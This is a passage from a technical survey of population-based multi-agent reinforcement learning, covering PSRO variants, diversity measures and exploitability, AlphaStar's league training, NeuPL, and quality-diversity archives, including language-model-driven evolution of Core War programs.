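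We measure a population's strength by the payoff that player 1 can guarantee with it when player 2 may use all three moves. With the original population, player 1 can guarantee 1/5 by choosing S and R′ with probability 2/5 each and P′ with probability 1/5. This mixture scores 1/5 against each of R, P and S. Player 1 cannot guarantee more with this population, because player 2 can hold every member of it to 1/5 by choosing R with probability 1/5 and P and S with probability 2/5 each.

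With S′ added, player 1 can mix R′, P′ and S′ evenly and score 1/3 against every move. Adding the strategy that plays half R and half R′ does not help player 1, because player 2's mixture above limits that strategy to 1/10.

| Addition | Gamescape | Policy hull | Guaranteed payoff | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| S′ | Unchanged | Larger | 1/3 | 1/3 |
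| Half R, half R′ | Larger | Larger | 1/5 | 2/5 |

The last column includes player 2's weakness. P′ scores 1 against both R and P, so the population exploitability is half the difference between 1 and player 1's guaranteed payoff.

Response diversity favours the wrong candidate here because player 2's population lacks S, the only opponent against which S and S′ differ. With that population, the squared distance from the gamescape is 0 for S′ and 0.19 for the other candidate. If the payoff table had columns for R, P and S, the distances would be 0.89 and 0.14, and response diversity would favour S′, the right choice. Yao and colleagues give a second example in a symmetric game, where a strategy that beats everything in the table by 1 is a worse addition than one that wins and loses by ½. Again, the difference can only come from opponents outside the table. A developer who rewards response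 diversity should therefore keep in the table opponents that the current equilibrium does not use.

### A larger policy hull and no gain in strength

The same example shows that enlarging the policy hull does not always lower population exploitability. No mixture of S, R′ and P′ plays R, so adding a strategy that plays R and R′ half the time each strictly enlarges the hull, yet population exploitability stays at 2/5. This is consistent with the proposition by Yao and colleagues, which is only that enlarging the hull cannot raise population exploitability.

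Their convergence theorem goes further. Until population exploitability reaches zero, it states, the exact solution of the PSD-PSRO objective will "strictly enlarge the PH and hence reduce the PE", where PH is the policy hull. Half R, half R′ does not refute this, since PSD-PSRO would not necessarily choose it. RPS-X, in which X beats rock, paper and scissors by 0.4 each, does refute it:

| Population | Next addition by plain PSRO | Population exploitability |
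|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Scissors | 0.4 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | X | 0.4 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, X | None | 0 |

A population of rock and paper can limit its loss to 0.4 by playing rock between 30 and 40 percent of the time. Adding scissors enlarges the hull but cannot reduce that loss, because X wins 0.4 against any mixture of the ordinary moves. PSD-PSRO also adds scissors rather than X at every diversity weight, because the two are equally far from the hull of rock and paper, and scissors scores more against the equilibrium, which is to play only paper. If every strategy plays each move at least 1 percent of the time, to keep the distances finite, population exploitability stalls at 0.38 instead of 0.4.

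The theorem's conclusion about convergence still holds, because it requires only that the hull grow. In a finite game, plain PSRO also reaches zero population exploitability, even if some of its additions don't lower it on their own. Adding Scissors is useful because it leads plain PSRO to X in the next round. But each addition takes training time, so a developer would prefer to find X directly.

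Adding a strategy to a population never makes its best available mixture more exploitable, so a diversity bonus cannot do harm in that sense. It can still waste training on a strategy that lowers population exploitability less than another would have.

### Pipeline PSRO

One way to get more from the same amount of time is to train several responses at once. Plain PSRO must finish each strategy before it can compute the next mixture. Pipeline PSRO, by McAleer and colleagues, overlaps the training:

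1. Begin with a fixed population, such as one random strategy, and stack several unfinished strategies in levels above it.
2. Train all the unfinished strategies in parallel. Each one trains against the equilibrium mixture of the fixed strategies and the unfinished strategies below it, and the program recomputes these mixtures from time to time.
3. When the lowest unfinished strategy stops improving, add it to the fixed population and start a new strategy at the top.

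In a rock-paper-scissors example, the fixed population contains rock, and two learners are still training. The lower learner gradually replaces rock with paper, while the upper learner trains against the lower one. Once the lower learner plays paper more than two thirds of the time, scissors is the best response to it, so the upper learner begins to learn scissors before the lower one has finished learning paper.

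Pipeline PSRO keeps the convergence guarantee of plain PSRO because its lowest learner still always trains against strategies that no longer change. The learners above it start training early, but their opponents keep changing, so McAleer and colleagues expect a speed-up smaller than the number of learners. An older parallel method, deep cognitive hierarchies, needs one learner for every strategy in the final population, so its user has to guess that number in advance. It also never freezes a strategy, so a late change near the bottom disturbs every level above.

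McAleer and colleagues tested Pipeline PSRO on Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree of roughly $10^{50}$ positions. Their program beat all existing programs for the game. Pipeline PSRO has no diversity bonus, so it is a useful comparison for methods that add one.

### The mixture game

Liu and colleagues made that comparison in the nine-hump game. They measured population effectivity by training an opponent against the finished population. The opponent starts with a random strategy and runs PSRO for 30 rounds, while the population responds with its best mixture. The number of learning steps per round sets the opponent's strength.

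| Method | Exploitability | Effectivity, opponent with 5 steps | With 15 steps | With 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PSRO | 0.547 | −0.021 | −0.312 | −0.546 |
| Rectified response | 0.549 | −0.021 | −0.312 | −0.546 |
| Pipeline PSRO | 0.132 | 0.402 | 0.110 | −0.125 |
| PSRO with expected cardinality | 0.132 | 0.405 | 0.115 | −0.123 |
| Pipeline PSRO with response bonus | 0.138 | 0.404 | 0.116 | −0.124 |
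| Pipeline PSRO with behavioural bonus | 0.411 | 0.402 | 0.110 | −0.126 |
| Pipeline PSRO with both bonuses | 0.133 | 0.405 | 0.116 | −0.122 |

Almost all the improvement over plain PSRO comes from switching to Pipeline PSRO. Against the strongest opponent, this switch raises effectivity by 0.421, and adding both diversity bonuses raises it by another 0.003. The bonuses do not reduce exploitability. Liu and colleagues conclude that their combined bonus always dominates the baselines in effectivity, but the response bonus alone scores higher at 15 steps, and at 20 steps the combined bonus leads expected cardinality by less than the reported uncertainty.

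As in the seven-hump game, a positive result means only that the test opponent was weak, so the results against the strongest opponent are the most informative.

Liu and colleagues define exploitability as a sum over both players, but the figures in this table cannot be sums unless their search for best responses was much too weak. Plain PSRO's best mixture loses at least 0.546, so its equilibrium mixture must lose at least that much too. If 0.547 were the sum for two players, the equilibrium mixture would lose only 0.273 per player. The figures make sense as the loss for one player, which in a symmetric game is also the average.

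Read this way, the two measures are consistent. Pipeline PSRO's best mixture loses between 0.125 and 0.132, so its equilibrium mixture is close to the best its strategies allow. With the behavioural bonus alone, the equilibrium mixture loses 0.411 and the best mixture only 0.126, which resembles the example where adding rock made the equilibrium worse.

The 0.411 is doubtful. The published paper and the preprint both print it as 41.132, in hundredths, and it is the only exploitability in the row with three decimal places. It could be a slip for 14.132. An appendix table by Liu and colleagues that varies the behavioural weight gives about 0.15 for weights up to 75 and between 0.33 and 0.63 for weights of 750 or more, so 0.411 and 0.141 are each plausible for some weight. If the table's label is correct, a heavy behavioural bonus does make the equilibrium mixture much more exploitable.

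Parallel training is also a doubtful explanation for the large gain, because the settings that Liu and colleagues list for this game include only one learner in the pipeline. With one learner, Pipeline PSRO trains one response at a time against fixed opponents, as plain PSRO does. Some other difference between the two programs must then explain the gain, such as how long each response trains or where it starts. The table is still good evidence that the diversity bonuses added little to Pipeline PSRO. To find out what made Pipeline PSRO better, a researcher would have to run both programs with the same starting points and training lengths, and vary only the number of learners.

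### Anytime PSRO

Another approach changes the mixture that the new strategy trains against. Anytime PSRO, a 2022 method by the developers of Pipeline PSRO and others, uses the population's least exploitable mixture instead of the equilibrium of its payoff table:

$$\sigma^*=\arg\min_{\sigma\in H}\;\max_{\pi}\;u(\pi,\sigma),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the full game. In RPS-X, this avoids the wasted step. With rock and paper in the population, a least exploitable mixture plays rock between 30 and 40 percent of the time. Anywhere inside that range, X is the only best response, so Anytime PSRO adds X without first adding scissors.

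In a large game, nobody can calculate this mixture exactly. Anytime PSRO approximates it with a procedure called RM-BR (regret minimisation against a best response), which trains an opponent while repeatedly adjusting the mixture. After each batch of games, the mixture shifts towards the strategies that would have done better against the opponent, and the opponent then trains briefly against the new mixture. If both learn well, the process approaches the least exploitable mixture, and the opponent becomes a response to it that the program can add to the population.

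Zhang and colleagues object that Anytime PSRO still responds to only one mixture and does not measure how much the new strategy improves the population. They propose comparing several candidate strategies by the population exploitability that would result from adding each one.

### Why the payoff table is not enough

Part of their case is the theorem that any rule for choosing mixtures from the table of known strategies alone can force PSRO to add every strategy in a game, or never reach an equilibrium. The proof works because such a rule is predictable. A designer can run the rule on the current table, see which mixture it chooses, and only then invent the next strategy. Each new strategy satisfies three conditions:

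- it is the best response to the current mixture
- it was not a best response to any earlier mixture
- it beats every strategy invented so far

The last strategy therefore beats all the others, so always playing it is an equilibrium, but PSRO finds it last. If the population already contains a good response to the rule's mixture, PSRO relearns an old strategy instead of learning a new one. If this keeps happening, it never reaches the equilibrium.

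Zhang and colleagues then prove that a different rule could solve such games quickly. For any odd number $S$, they construct a game with $N$ strategies and an equilibrium that uses $S$ of them. The original rule either fails or needs at least $N-1$ additions, while a rule designed for that game needs at most $S+2$. With 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses only one, that is at least 99 additions against at most three. The delay therefore comes from the rule and not the game, although the faster rule is not a practical algorithm because it requires payoffs from outside the population.

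The theorem assumes exact best responses to the chosen mixture. PSD-PSRO adds a diversity bonus that changes the response, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The theorem also does not imply that a bonus would help, because a strategy that differs from the population can be as far from the equilibrium as an ordinary best response.

### How Global PSRO chooses an addition

Zhang and colleagues call their algorithm Global PSRO. Each round has the following steps:

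1. Form 16 mixtures of the current population. One is the equilibrium of the payoff table, and the program draws the other 15 at random.
2. Train one neural network to respond to all 16. The network receives the mixture as an input, so each mixture gives a different candidate strategy.
3. For each candidate, imagine adding it to the population and estimate the resulting population exploitability with RM-BR. One more shared network plays the opponents.
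4. Add the candidate with the lowest estimate. Also add the opponent that the program trained against that candidate's expanded population, which is the strategy Anytime PSRO would add next.

Random mixtures help because different mixtures have different best responses. In RPS-X with rock and paper in the population, X is the best response to 10 percent of all mixtures, so the chance that at least one of 15 random mixtures leads to X is about 79 percent. Scissors and paper would also be candidates, but adding either leaves population exploitability at 0.4, while adding X reduces it to zero. If no random mixture leads to X, the opponent from step 4 still does, provided that training finds the best response to that opponent.

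The estimates in step 3 can be too low if the opponent has not learned to exploit a particular population. This is most suspicious when the best mixture hardly uses the new candidate, because the population is then almost the same as before. Global PSRO therefore adds a correction to the estimate:

$$\text{score}=\text{estimate}+(1-w)\,(\text{old estimate}-\text{opponent's result against the old mixture}),$$

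where $w$ is the candidate's weight in the new mixture. Suppose the old population has an estimate of 0.30, and a candidate appears to reduce it to 0.20. The opponent used for that candidate scores only 0.22 against the old mixture, so it falls 0.08 short of what a better opponent achieved. If the candidate has a weight of 5 percent, its score is 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.08 ≈ 0.28. With a weight of 60 percent, it would be 0.23.

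With exact responses, Global PSRO reaches an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, because it includes the ordinary equilibrium response among its candidates and prefers that response in a tie. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, on a family of games like those in the worst-case theorem, the expected number of additions is at most

$$\min\Big\{2+\frac{2S}{1-(1-c)^{K-1}},\;N-1\Big\},$$

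where $K$ is the number of mixtures and $c$ is a lower bound on the chance that one random mixture leads to a given missing strategy. With 100 strategies, $S=1$, $K=16$ and $c=0.01$, the limit is about 16 additions. With $c=0.001$, it is 99, the same as adding everything. The guarantee is therefore useful only if random mixtures have a reasonable chance of finding the missing strategies.

### Results and cost

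Zhang and colleagues compared the methods in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, a small version of Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, with four runs each. They gave every method the same number of environment steps (single moves in the game simulator). Global PSRO had the lowest population exploitability in every game except Kuhn poker, where plain PSRO was competitive and sometimes slightly better. Kuhn poker is so small that the payoff table soon resembles the full game.

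The largest test was 13-card Goofspiel. The table shows the estimated population exploitability of Global PSRO and some competing methods at three budgets. NeuPL (neural population learning) stores a whole population in one network, and Global PSRO stores its candidates the same way.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
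| NeuPL with α-Rank mixtures | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| PSD-PSRO with equal mixtures | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Plain PSRO | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |

With half the full budget, Global PSRO did better than every other method did with the full budget. At the smallest budget, however, NeuPL did better than Global PSRO.

In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested the diversity bonus from PSD-PSRO directly by running PSRO with four rules for choosing the mixture, each with and without the bonus. One of these rules, projected replicator dynamics, gives every stored strategy a minimum probability.

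| Rule for the mixture | 19.2 million steps, no bonus | With bonus | 153.6 million steps, no bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| α-Rank | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Equal mixture | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.230 | 0.149 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 0.309 |

At the smallest budget, the bonus made the population weaker under all four rules. At the largest, it made the population stronger under three of them and slightly weaker under the equilibrium rule. This suggests that diversity slows early progress but may strengthen the population later. The diversity weight was 0.03 throughout, however, and another value might change the pattern.

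The smaller differences may be noise. True population exploitability cannot rise while a method only adds strategies, but the estimate for Global PSRO rises from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps, and the estimate for plain PSRO with equal mixtures rises from 0.200 to 0.254 late in the run. Errors of 0.03 to 0.05 are therefore possible. That is more than the final difference under the equilibrium or α-Rank rule, but less than Global PSRO's lead of 0.086 over NeuPL. In Goofspiel, however, the experimenters judged the final populations with the same kind of estimate that Global PSRO used to choose its strategies, though with a larger budget. If the estimate systematically misses some weaknesses, Global PSRO may look better than it is.

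To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues changed one part at a time in the smaller games. The most damaging changes included choosing at random among the same 16 candidates and training only against the equilibrium mixture. The method therefore needed both varied candidates and a way to select among them. Replacing the estimates with exact population exploitability improved results only modestly. Adding a diversity bonus when training the candidates also helped overall, mostly in Leduc poker, with small or inconsistent gains elsewhere. A diversity bonus may therefore be more useful for generating candidates than for deciding which ones to accept.

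Global PSRO limits the number of training steps it needs mainly by sharing networks. In 13-card Goofspiel, it uses 2.4 million steps per round to train all the candidates, an average of 150,000 each, and another 2.4 million to compare them. Because it adds two strategies per round, it uses 2.4 million steps per strategy, the same as plain PSRO. Training 16 separate candidates and 16 separate opponents for 2.4 million steps each would take 76.8 million steps in a single round, half the total step budget.

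Global PSRO can take more computing time for the same number of steps, because it must also update 16 mixtures, up to 300 times per round in Goofspiel, and its networks have to learn responses to many mixtures at once. The experiments used a machine with eight graphics processors, but the comparison does not include running times. A developer whose simulator is fast, so that training the networks takes most of the computing time, would benefit from timing both methods before choosing.

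### The value of beating weak opponents

Population exploitability and population effectivity both measure performance against a worst-case opponent. They don't measure another benefit that Liu and colleagues expect from diversity, the ability to adapt quickly to different opponents.

In RPS-X, a population containing only X already has zero population exploitability. Against a player who always chooses rock, X wins 0.4 per game and paper wins 1. Deleting paper would therefore reduce the payoff against that opponent by 0.6 per game, and neither measure would reflect the loss.

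The player has to recognise the opponent to collect the extra payoff. Suppose the opponent always plays one of the three ordinary moves, each equally likely. A player who guesses the move and plays its counter wins 1 if the guess is right. A wrong guess loses half the time and ties half the time, for an average of −½. Guessing beats playing X only if the player is right more than 60 percent of the time.

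This argument does not justify every form of diversity. In the example by Yao and colleagues, an equal mix of R and R′ never scores more than R′ against any opponent, so it doesn't help exploit weak players either. Liu and colleagues measured goal differences against built-in football opponents of varying skill, but did not test how quickly a population adapts to an unfamiliar opponent. A developer can measure this by keeping some weak opponents out of training, letting the finished population play a few games against each, and recording how much it then wins with the strategy it selects.

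## Training diverse populations in large games

In a game like StarCraft, training one response can take days, and nobody can calculate how far it falls short of the best one. Developers of large systems have often kept strategies distinct by how they organise training instead of by adding a diversity bonus. Some give learners different roles in a league, some store a population in one neural network, and some keep an archive with a separate slot for each kind of strategy.

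### AlphaStar's league

The best-known league produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that it reached a higher rating in online matches than 99.8 percent of ranked human players. Its league had 12 learners and, by the end, almost 900 frozen players, which are saved copies of the learners at earlier points in training. All the learners started from networks that imitated human play, trained on 971,000 recorded games. They had three roles:

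| Role | Learners | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Starts over afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 50% frozen players, 35% current main agents, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or earlier versions if those are too strong | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
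| League exploiter | 6 | Frozen players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | One time in four |

A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, so it might find an early attack that any prepared opponent could stop. Once a copy of it joins the league, the main agents can practise against the attack until it no longer works. The exploiter then returns to imitating humans, so it may find a different weakness instead of refining the old attack. League exploiters, by contrast, look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

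The league also chooses frozen opponents by difficulty. If $x_B$ is the learner's win rate against player $B$, the probability of drawing $B$ is

$$P(B)=\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}.$$

The usual choice is $f(x)=(1-x)^p$ for some positive $p$, which favours opponents that beat the learner. A learner that loses nearly every game gets little information about what to improve, so main exploiters and struggling main agents use $f(x)=x(1-x)$, which favours even matches. With $p=2$ and four opponents, the rules give these probabilities:

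| Learner's win rate | Equal choice | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 70% | 25% | 8% | 35% |
| 50% | 25% | 22% | 42% |
| 10% | 25% | 70% | 15% |

The squared rule differs most from equal choice when a weakness is rare. Suppose a main agent wins 90 percent of its games against each of 99 frozen players but only 10 percent against one exploiter. It would meet the exploiter in 1 percent of its games with equal choice and in 45 percent with the squared rule.

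Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as a smooth approximation to improving the worst result. Against a fixed set of opponents, a learner that follows the gradient of its weighted win rates reduces $\sum_B(1-x_B)^{p+1}$, which depends mostly on the worst match-ups. With $p=2$, this sum is 0.34 for a strategy that wins 90 percent of games against one opponent and 30 percent against another, and 0.16 for a strategy that wins 60 and 55 percent. Training therefore favors the second strategy, even though its average win rate is lower.

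The rectified response has the opposite emphasis, since it trains a strategy only against opponents that the strategy already beats or ties. In the example with 100 frozen players, the strategy would never practise against the exploiter. The rectified response can fill a population with narrow specialists. In AlphaStar's league, such specialists are useful as practice opponents, and only the main agents go on to play people.

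### What each part of the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the method in a smaller setting, with one map, one of the game's three races and 10 billion training steps. That many steps would take a little over two days at the speed of the main run, compared with 44 days for the full league. Relative population performance is given here as a win rate, so 50 percent means that two leagues are evenly matched when each plays its best mix of strategies.

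| League | Main agent's Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped, but the Elo test may favour the largest league because only that league had practised against league exploiters of its own. The test's opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, along with 20 main agents and 17 hand-picked strategies.

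Another test varied how main agents chose their opponents, with no exploiters in the league:

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play provided nearly all the agents' strength, but it produced agents that lost to some of their own earlier versions. Adding past opponents to training fixed this forgetting but raised the Elo rating by only 21 points, so the rating alone would not have shown the main benefit.

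Human data mattered more than either change. Without it, the rating was 149. Starting from the imitation network raised the rating to 1,020, adding a penalty for departing from human play raised it to 1,400, and also rewarding main agents for following build orders sampled from human games raised it to 1,540. The exploiters then added 284 points. Much of the league's variety therefore came from human data, and exploiters alone are unlikely to replace it for a developer without a large collection of human games.

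Counting only win rates of at least 70 percent, Vinyals and colleagues found about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles in the finished league that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones. The league's 900 strategies can therefore look highly cyclic or almost transitive, depending on whether a researcher includes the exploiters.

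AlphaStar's rating against people does not measure its exploitability, because it played under anonymous accounts and opponents could not study it over repeated matches. Training the league also took 384 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days, with 192,000 matches running at a time. Each of the 12 learners used 32 of the chips and ran 16,000 of the matches.

### Smaller leagues since AlphaStar

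*TStarBot-X* (2020) tried AlphaStar's league structure, using one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. It generated game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and consumed it at 1/30, and the league did not work as its developers had hoped. Later systems have mostly simplified the league or reduced the resources needed to train its exploiters. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) keeps the three roles but aims to train exploiters with less data. In simulated football, *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) uses a main agent that plays every opponent and a single exploiter that starts over in each generation and plays only the newest main agent.

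Some recent leagues have no exploiters and get their variety from fixed opponents. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one racer against its own past versions and 20 fixed opponents. Four of these were trained only for fast laps and ignore other racers. The other 16 are copies, saved at various stages of training, of four agents that learned by racing one another. The four that trained together learned to coordinate, but their coordination failed with racers they had not trained with.

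*AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker system, keeps a league of fixed size. The current agent replaces the lowest-rated member if its own Elo rating is higher. This keeps the league strong, but it can remove the only strategy of its kind. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors league contains two papers, one rock and one scissors. Rock has the lowest average score because it loses to both papers. A second scissors would score higher and replace rock, leaving nothing that beats scissors. AlphaExploitem reduces this risk by also training against past versions of the agent and hand-written opponents with obvious flaws, such as betting too aggressively.

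*Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of a card game with chance and hidden information, found that keeping fixed outside opponents in training lowered an agent's rank against other league agents, but the same agents did best against every outside opponent in the test. Three reasonable ways of ranking the agents gave three different winners, so the study recommends reporting a rating, a match record and results against outside opponents together. It also trained a single student agent to imitate five specialists and a rule-based bot, but the student was weaker than its best teacher, so combining diverse strategies does not necessarily produce a stronger one.

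A league does not guarantee low exploitability either. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents for the fighting game Street Fighter and then trained a new opponent against each finished agent. League training and PSRO both improved robustness, but the new opponents eventually won more than half their games against agents from every method.

### One network for a whole population

A league trains many separate networks, and each may have to learn the same basic skills. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022), in *NeuPL*, store the whole population in one network instead. The network receives an extra input, a mixture of opponents, and learns to play a good response to whichever mixture it receives. Neural population learning, or NeuPL, can follow the same sequence of responses as PSRO:

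1. Set a maximum number of strategies and fix the first one, which can be very weak.
2. For each later strategy, compute the equilibrium mixture of the strategies before it. That mixture is both the strategy's training target and its label in the network.
3. Train the network on all the different labels at the same time.
4. Update the estimated payoffs, recompute the mixtures and return to step 3.

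A second network can estimate the payoffs from the training games, which reduces the cost of filling in the payoff table. In rock-paper-scissors with four places and rock as the fixed first strategy, training goes like this:

| Stage | Strategy 2 trains against | Strategy 3 trains against | Strategy 4 trains against | Different labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beats rock yet | Rock | Rock | Rock | 1 |
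| Strategy 2 has learned paper | Rock | Paper | Paper | 2 |
| Strategy 3 has learned scissors | Rock | Paper | One third of each | 3 |

Strategies with the same label are identical, so the population grows only when a new strategy changes the equilibrium. The developer doesn't have to decide when a response is finished, because every strategy keeps training. Liu, Marris and colleagues prove that the method converges to the same kind of sequence as PSRO if training finds exact best responses and each strategy depends only on earlier ones. If the population can hold enough strategies, the sequence leads to an equilibrium.

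The main test was running-with-scissors, in which two players walk around a grid collecting rocks, papers and scissors and then compare what they hold. Each player sees only a four-by-four area in front of it and has to guess what the other is collecting. The first three learned strategies each concentrated on one resource. The fourth was to watch the opponent and counter what it was collecting, and the fifth was to deceive a player using the fourth.

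To test whether skills carried over between strategies, the researchers froze equilibrium mixtures of the first two, four and seven strategies and trained new learners to beat them. Some learners started with random weights, while others started with the parts of the trained network that process observations and remember earlier events. The learners with random weights could beat the mixture of two, but took longer to learn how. They failed against the mixtures of four and seven even after long training, while the learners with trained parts succeeded. The results, from five repetitions of each setting, support the conclusion that shared skills made stronger opponents beatable.

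A NeuPL population of eight also beat populations of eight from four versions of PSRO, including versions with twice as many training updates. PSRO still lost when each of its strategies started from the previous one's weights. This comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from sharing a network, because NeuPL also keeps improving its early strategies while PSRO freezes them.

The Goofspiel experiment in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* provides a separate check because it ran both NeuPL and PSRO with α-Rank mixtures. NeuPL's population was much less exploitable than PSRO's early in training, but by the end the difference was small enough to be noise. Sharing a network therefore seems to help most when the training budget is small.

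### What sharing risks

PSRO keeps its old strategies fixed, while every update to a shared network may change all the strategies in it. If two strategies need opposite reactions to the same situation, improving one can make the other worse, a problem known as negative transfer. The network might also play almost the same way for several strategy labels that differ only slightly.

NeuPL's measure of population size would not detect this, because it counts distinct labels rather than distinct behaviours. It would count "half rock, half paper" and "51 percent rock, 49 percent paper" as two strategies, although paper is the best response to both. In running-with-scissors, the number of labels levelled off at 12 however large the population was allowed to grow. Liu, Marris and colleagues suggest that new exploiters became too hard to find, but they also note that the number depends on the network's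 capacity. To tell these explanations apart, a developer could freeze the 12 strategies and train a separate network against their equilibrium. If the separate network finds a winning strategy, the shared network stopped too early.

### Responding to any mixture

NeuPL learns responses only to the mixtures that its equilibrium calculations produce. In *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) add random mixtures to the training. The resulting method, Simplex-NeuPL, can use information about an opponent. For example, a player who expects the opponent to play mostly rock can enter that belief as the label and get a suitable response without further training.

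The first test used five-card Goofspiel with hidden bids, a game small enough that exact best responses can be calculated. When the network received the opponent's true mixture, it scored almost as much as the exact best response. When it received an even mixture, which gave it no information about the opponent, it scored less, about as much as the population's equilibrium mixture.

In running-with-scissors, the network with no information did much better than the equilibrium mixture against randomly drawn opponents. The equilibrium mixture picks one strategy before the game and keeps it throughout, while the network can observe the opponent before choosing a strategy. In Goofspiel, every bid affects the score at once, so players have less opportunity to observe first. The running-with-scissors result is direct evidence that a diverse population can help a network adjust to an opponent during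 a game, a benefit that exploitability does not measure.

Training without random mixtures worked badly, and so did training on them alone, possibly because uniformly random mixtures rarely put most of their weight on one strategy. With eight strategies, only one mixture in 16 does, so the network gets little practice at the focused responses that produce new strategies. Using both kinds of mixture gave the best results against eight opponents from outside the population, though each setting had only three runs.

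### Archives with a place for each kind

In a rating-based league, every strategy competes with every other for a place. In an archive, a strategy competes only with others of its kind. The standard method is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The developer chooses some features of behaviour, divides their possible values into cells and keeps the best strategy found for each cell:

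1. Pick a strategy from the archive at random and change it slightly.
2. Play the new version to measure its score and its features.
3. If its cell is empty, store it. If not, keep whichever of the two strategies scores higher.
4. Repeat.

Suppose an archive sorts programs by how many processes they start and how much memory they touch, and holds four programs:

| | Little memory | Much memory |
|---|---|---|
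| **Few processes** | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| **Many processes** | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A new program that uses few processes and little memory and scores 0.35 replaces the program in the archive that scores 0.30, even though the other three programs score higher. A league that kept only the highest-rated programs would reject the new one. The archive keeps it because a later change might turn it into a strong program.

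Scores in a competitive game depend on the opponents, so the archive also needs a rule for choosing them. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) alternates between two sides, Red and Blue. The algorithm builds a separate archive of Red strategies against each of several Blue opponents. It then pools the Red strategies, groups them by behaviour and takes the best from each group as Blue's next opponents. The grouping prevents near-copies of one successful strategy from filling the set of opponents.

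### Programs that compete for a computer

Language models have made archives more practical because they can rewrite a strategy's program into a new version that runs, whereas a random change usually breaks it. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash one another. Warriors split points equally while they survive, so if one of two warriors crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the other gets 0.5.

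The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors, with an archive sorted by the number of processes and the amount of memory touched. The researchers first ran a separate search against each of 294 warriors written by people:

| Warriors | Human warriors beaten |
|---|---|
| One from the language model, without search | 1.7% |
| Best of eight from the language model | 22.1% |
| Best of all the evolved specialists | 89.1% |

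Together, the specialists beat or tied 96.3 percent of the human warriors, but a single specialist did so for only 27.9 percent on average. The larger figure applies only if the player knows which specialist to use against each opponent. A large collection of strategies can therefore include a suitable one for most opponents even if none of them is strong on its own.

In the full method, each round evolves a new warrior to survive in a battle with all the earlier winners, much like fictitious play. Over the rounds, the new warriors beat or tied a growing share of 317 human-designed warriors they had not trained against. One winner beat 80 percent of human-designed warriors. Keeping ten past winners as opponents instead of one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77 percent.

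The archive operates within each round and only its best warrior passes to the next, so it is a search tool rather than the final population. Kumar and colleagues tested the archive's value by putting all warriors in a single cell, so that only the best survived. The search then found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds. This is good evidence that poor but unusual programs can lead to better ones.

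### Letting a language model judge novelty

An archive with fixed cells can separate strategies only by differences its designer anticipated. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) removes the cells. In its quality-diversity self-play algorithm, a language model writes each strategy as a Python program, and another model converts the code into a list of 64 numbers. The algorithm finds the archived programs whose lists are most similar to the new program's, and the language model judges whether the new program is different from them. The archive keeps the program if it is different. Otherwise, the program competes with its nearest neighbour for one place.

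The researchers tested this in Car Tag, where a fast car with a wide turning circle chases a slower but more agile opponent. They compared it with three alternatives: improving a single strategy for each side, searching only for novelty, and asking for new programs without reporting any results. Each method produced 250 programs per side. Some programs followed simple rules, while others searched through possible future moves or predicted the opponent's position.

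To compare diversity, the researchers placed the programs on a map with 625 cells and averaged the best win rate in each cell, counting empty cells as zero. A method that fills 100 cells with an average win rate of 60 percent scores 0.096, while one that fills 200 cells with an average of 40 percent scores 0.128. Quality-diversity self-play had the highest average score. Searching only for novelty also covered much of the map, but with weaker programs.

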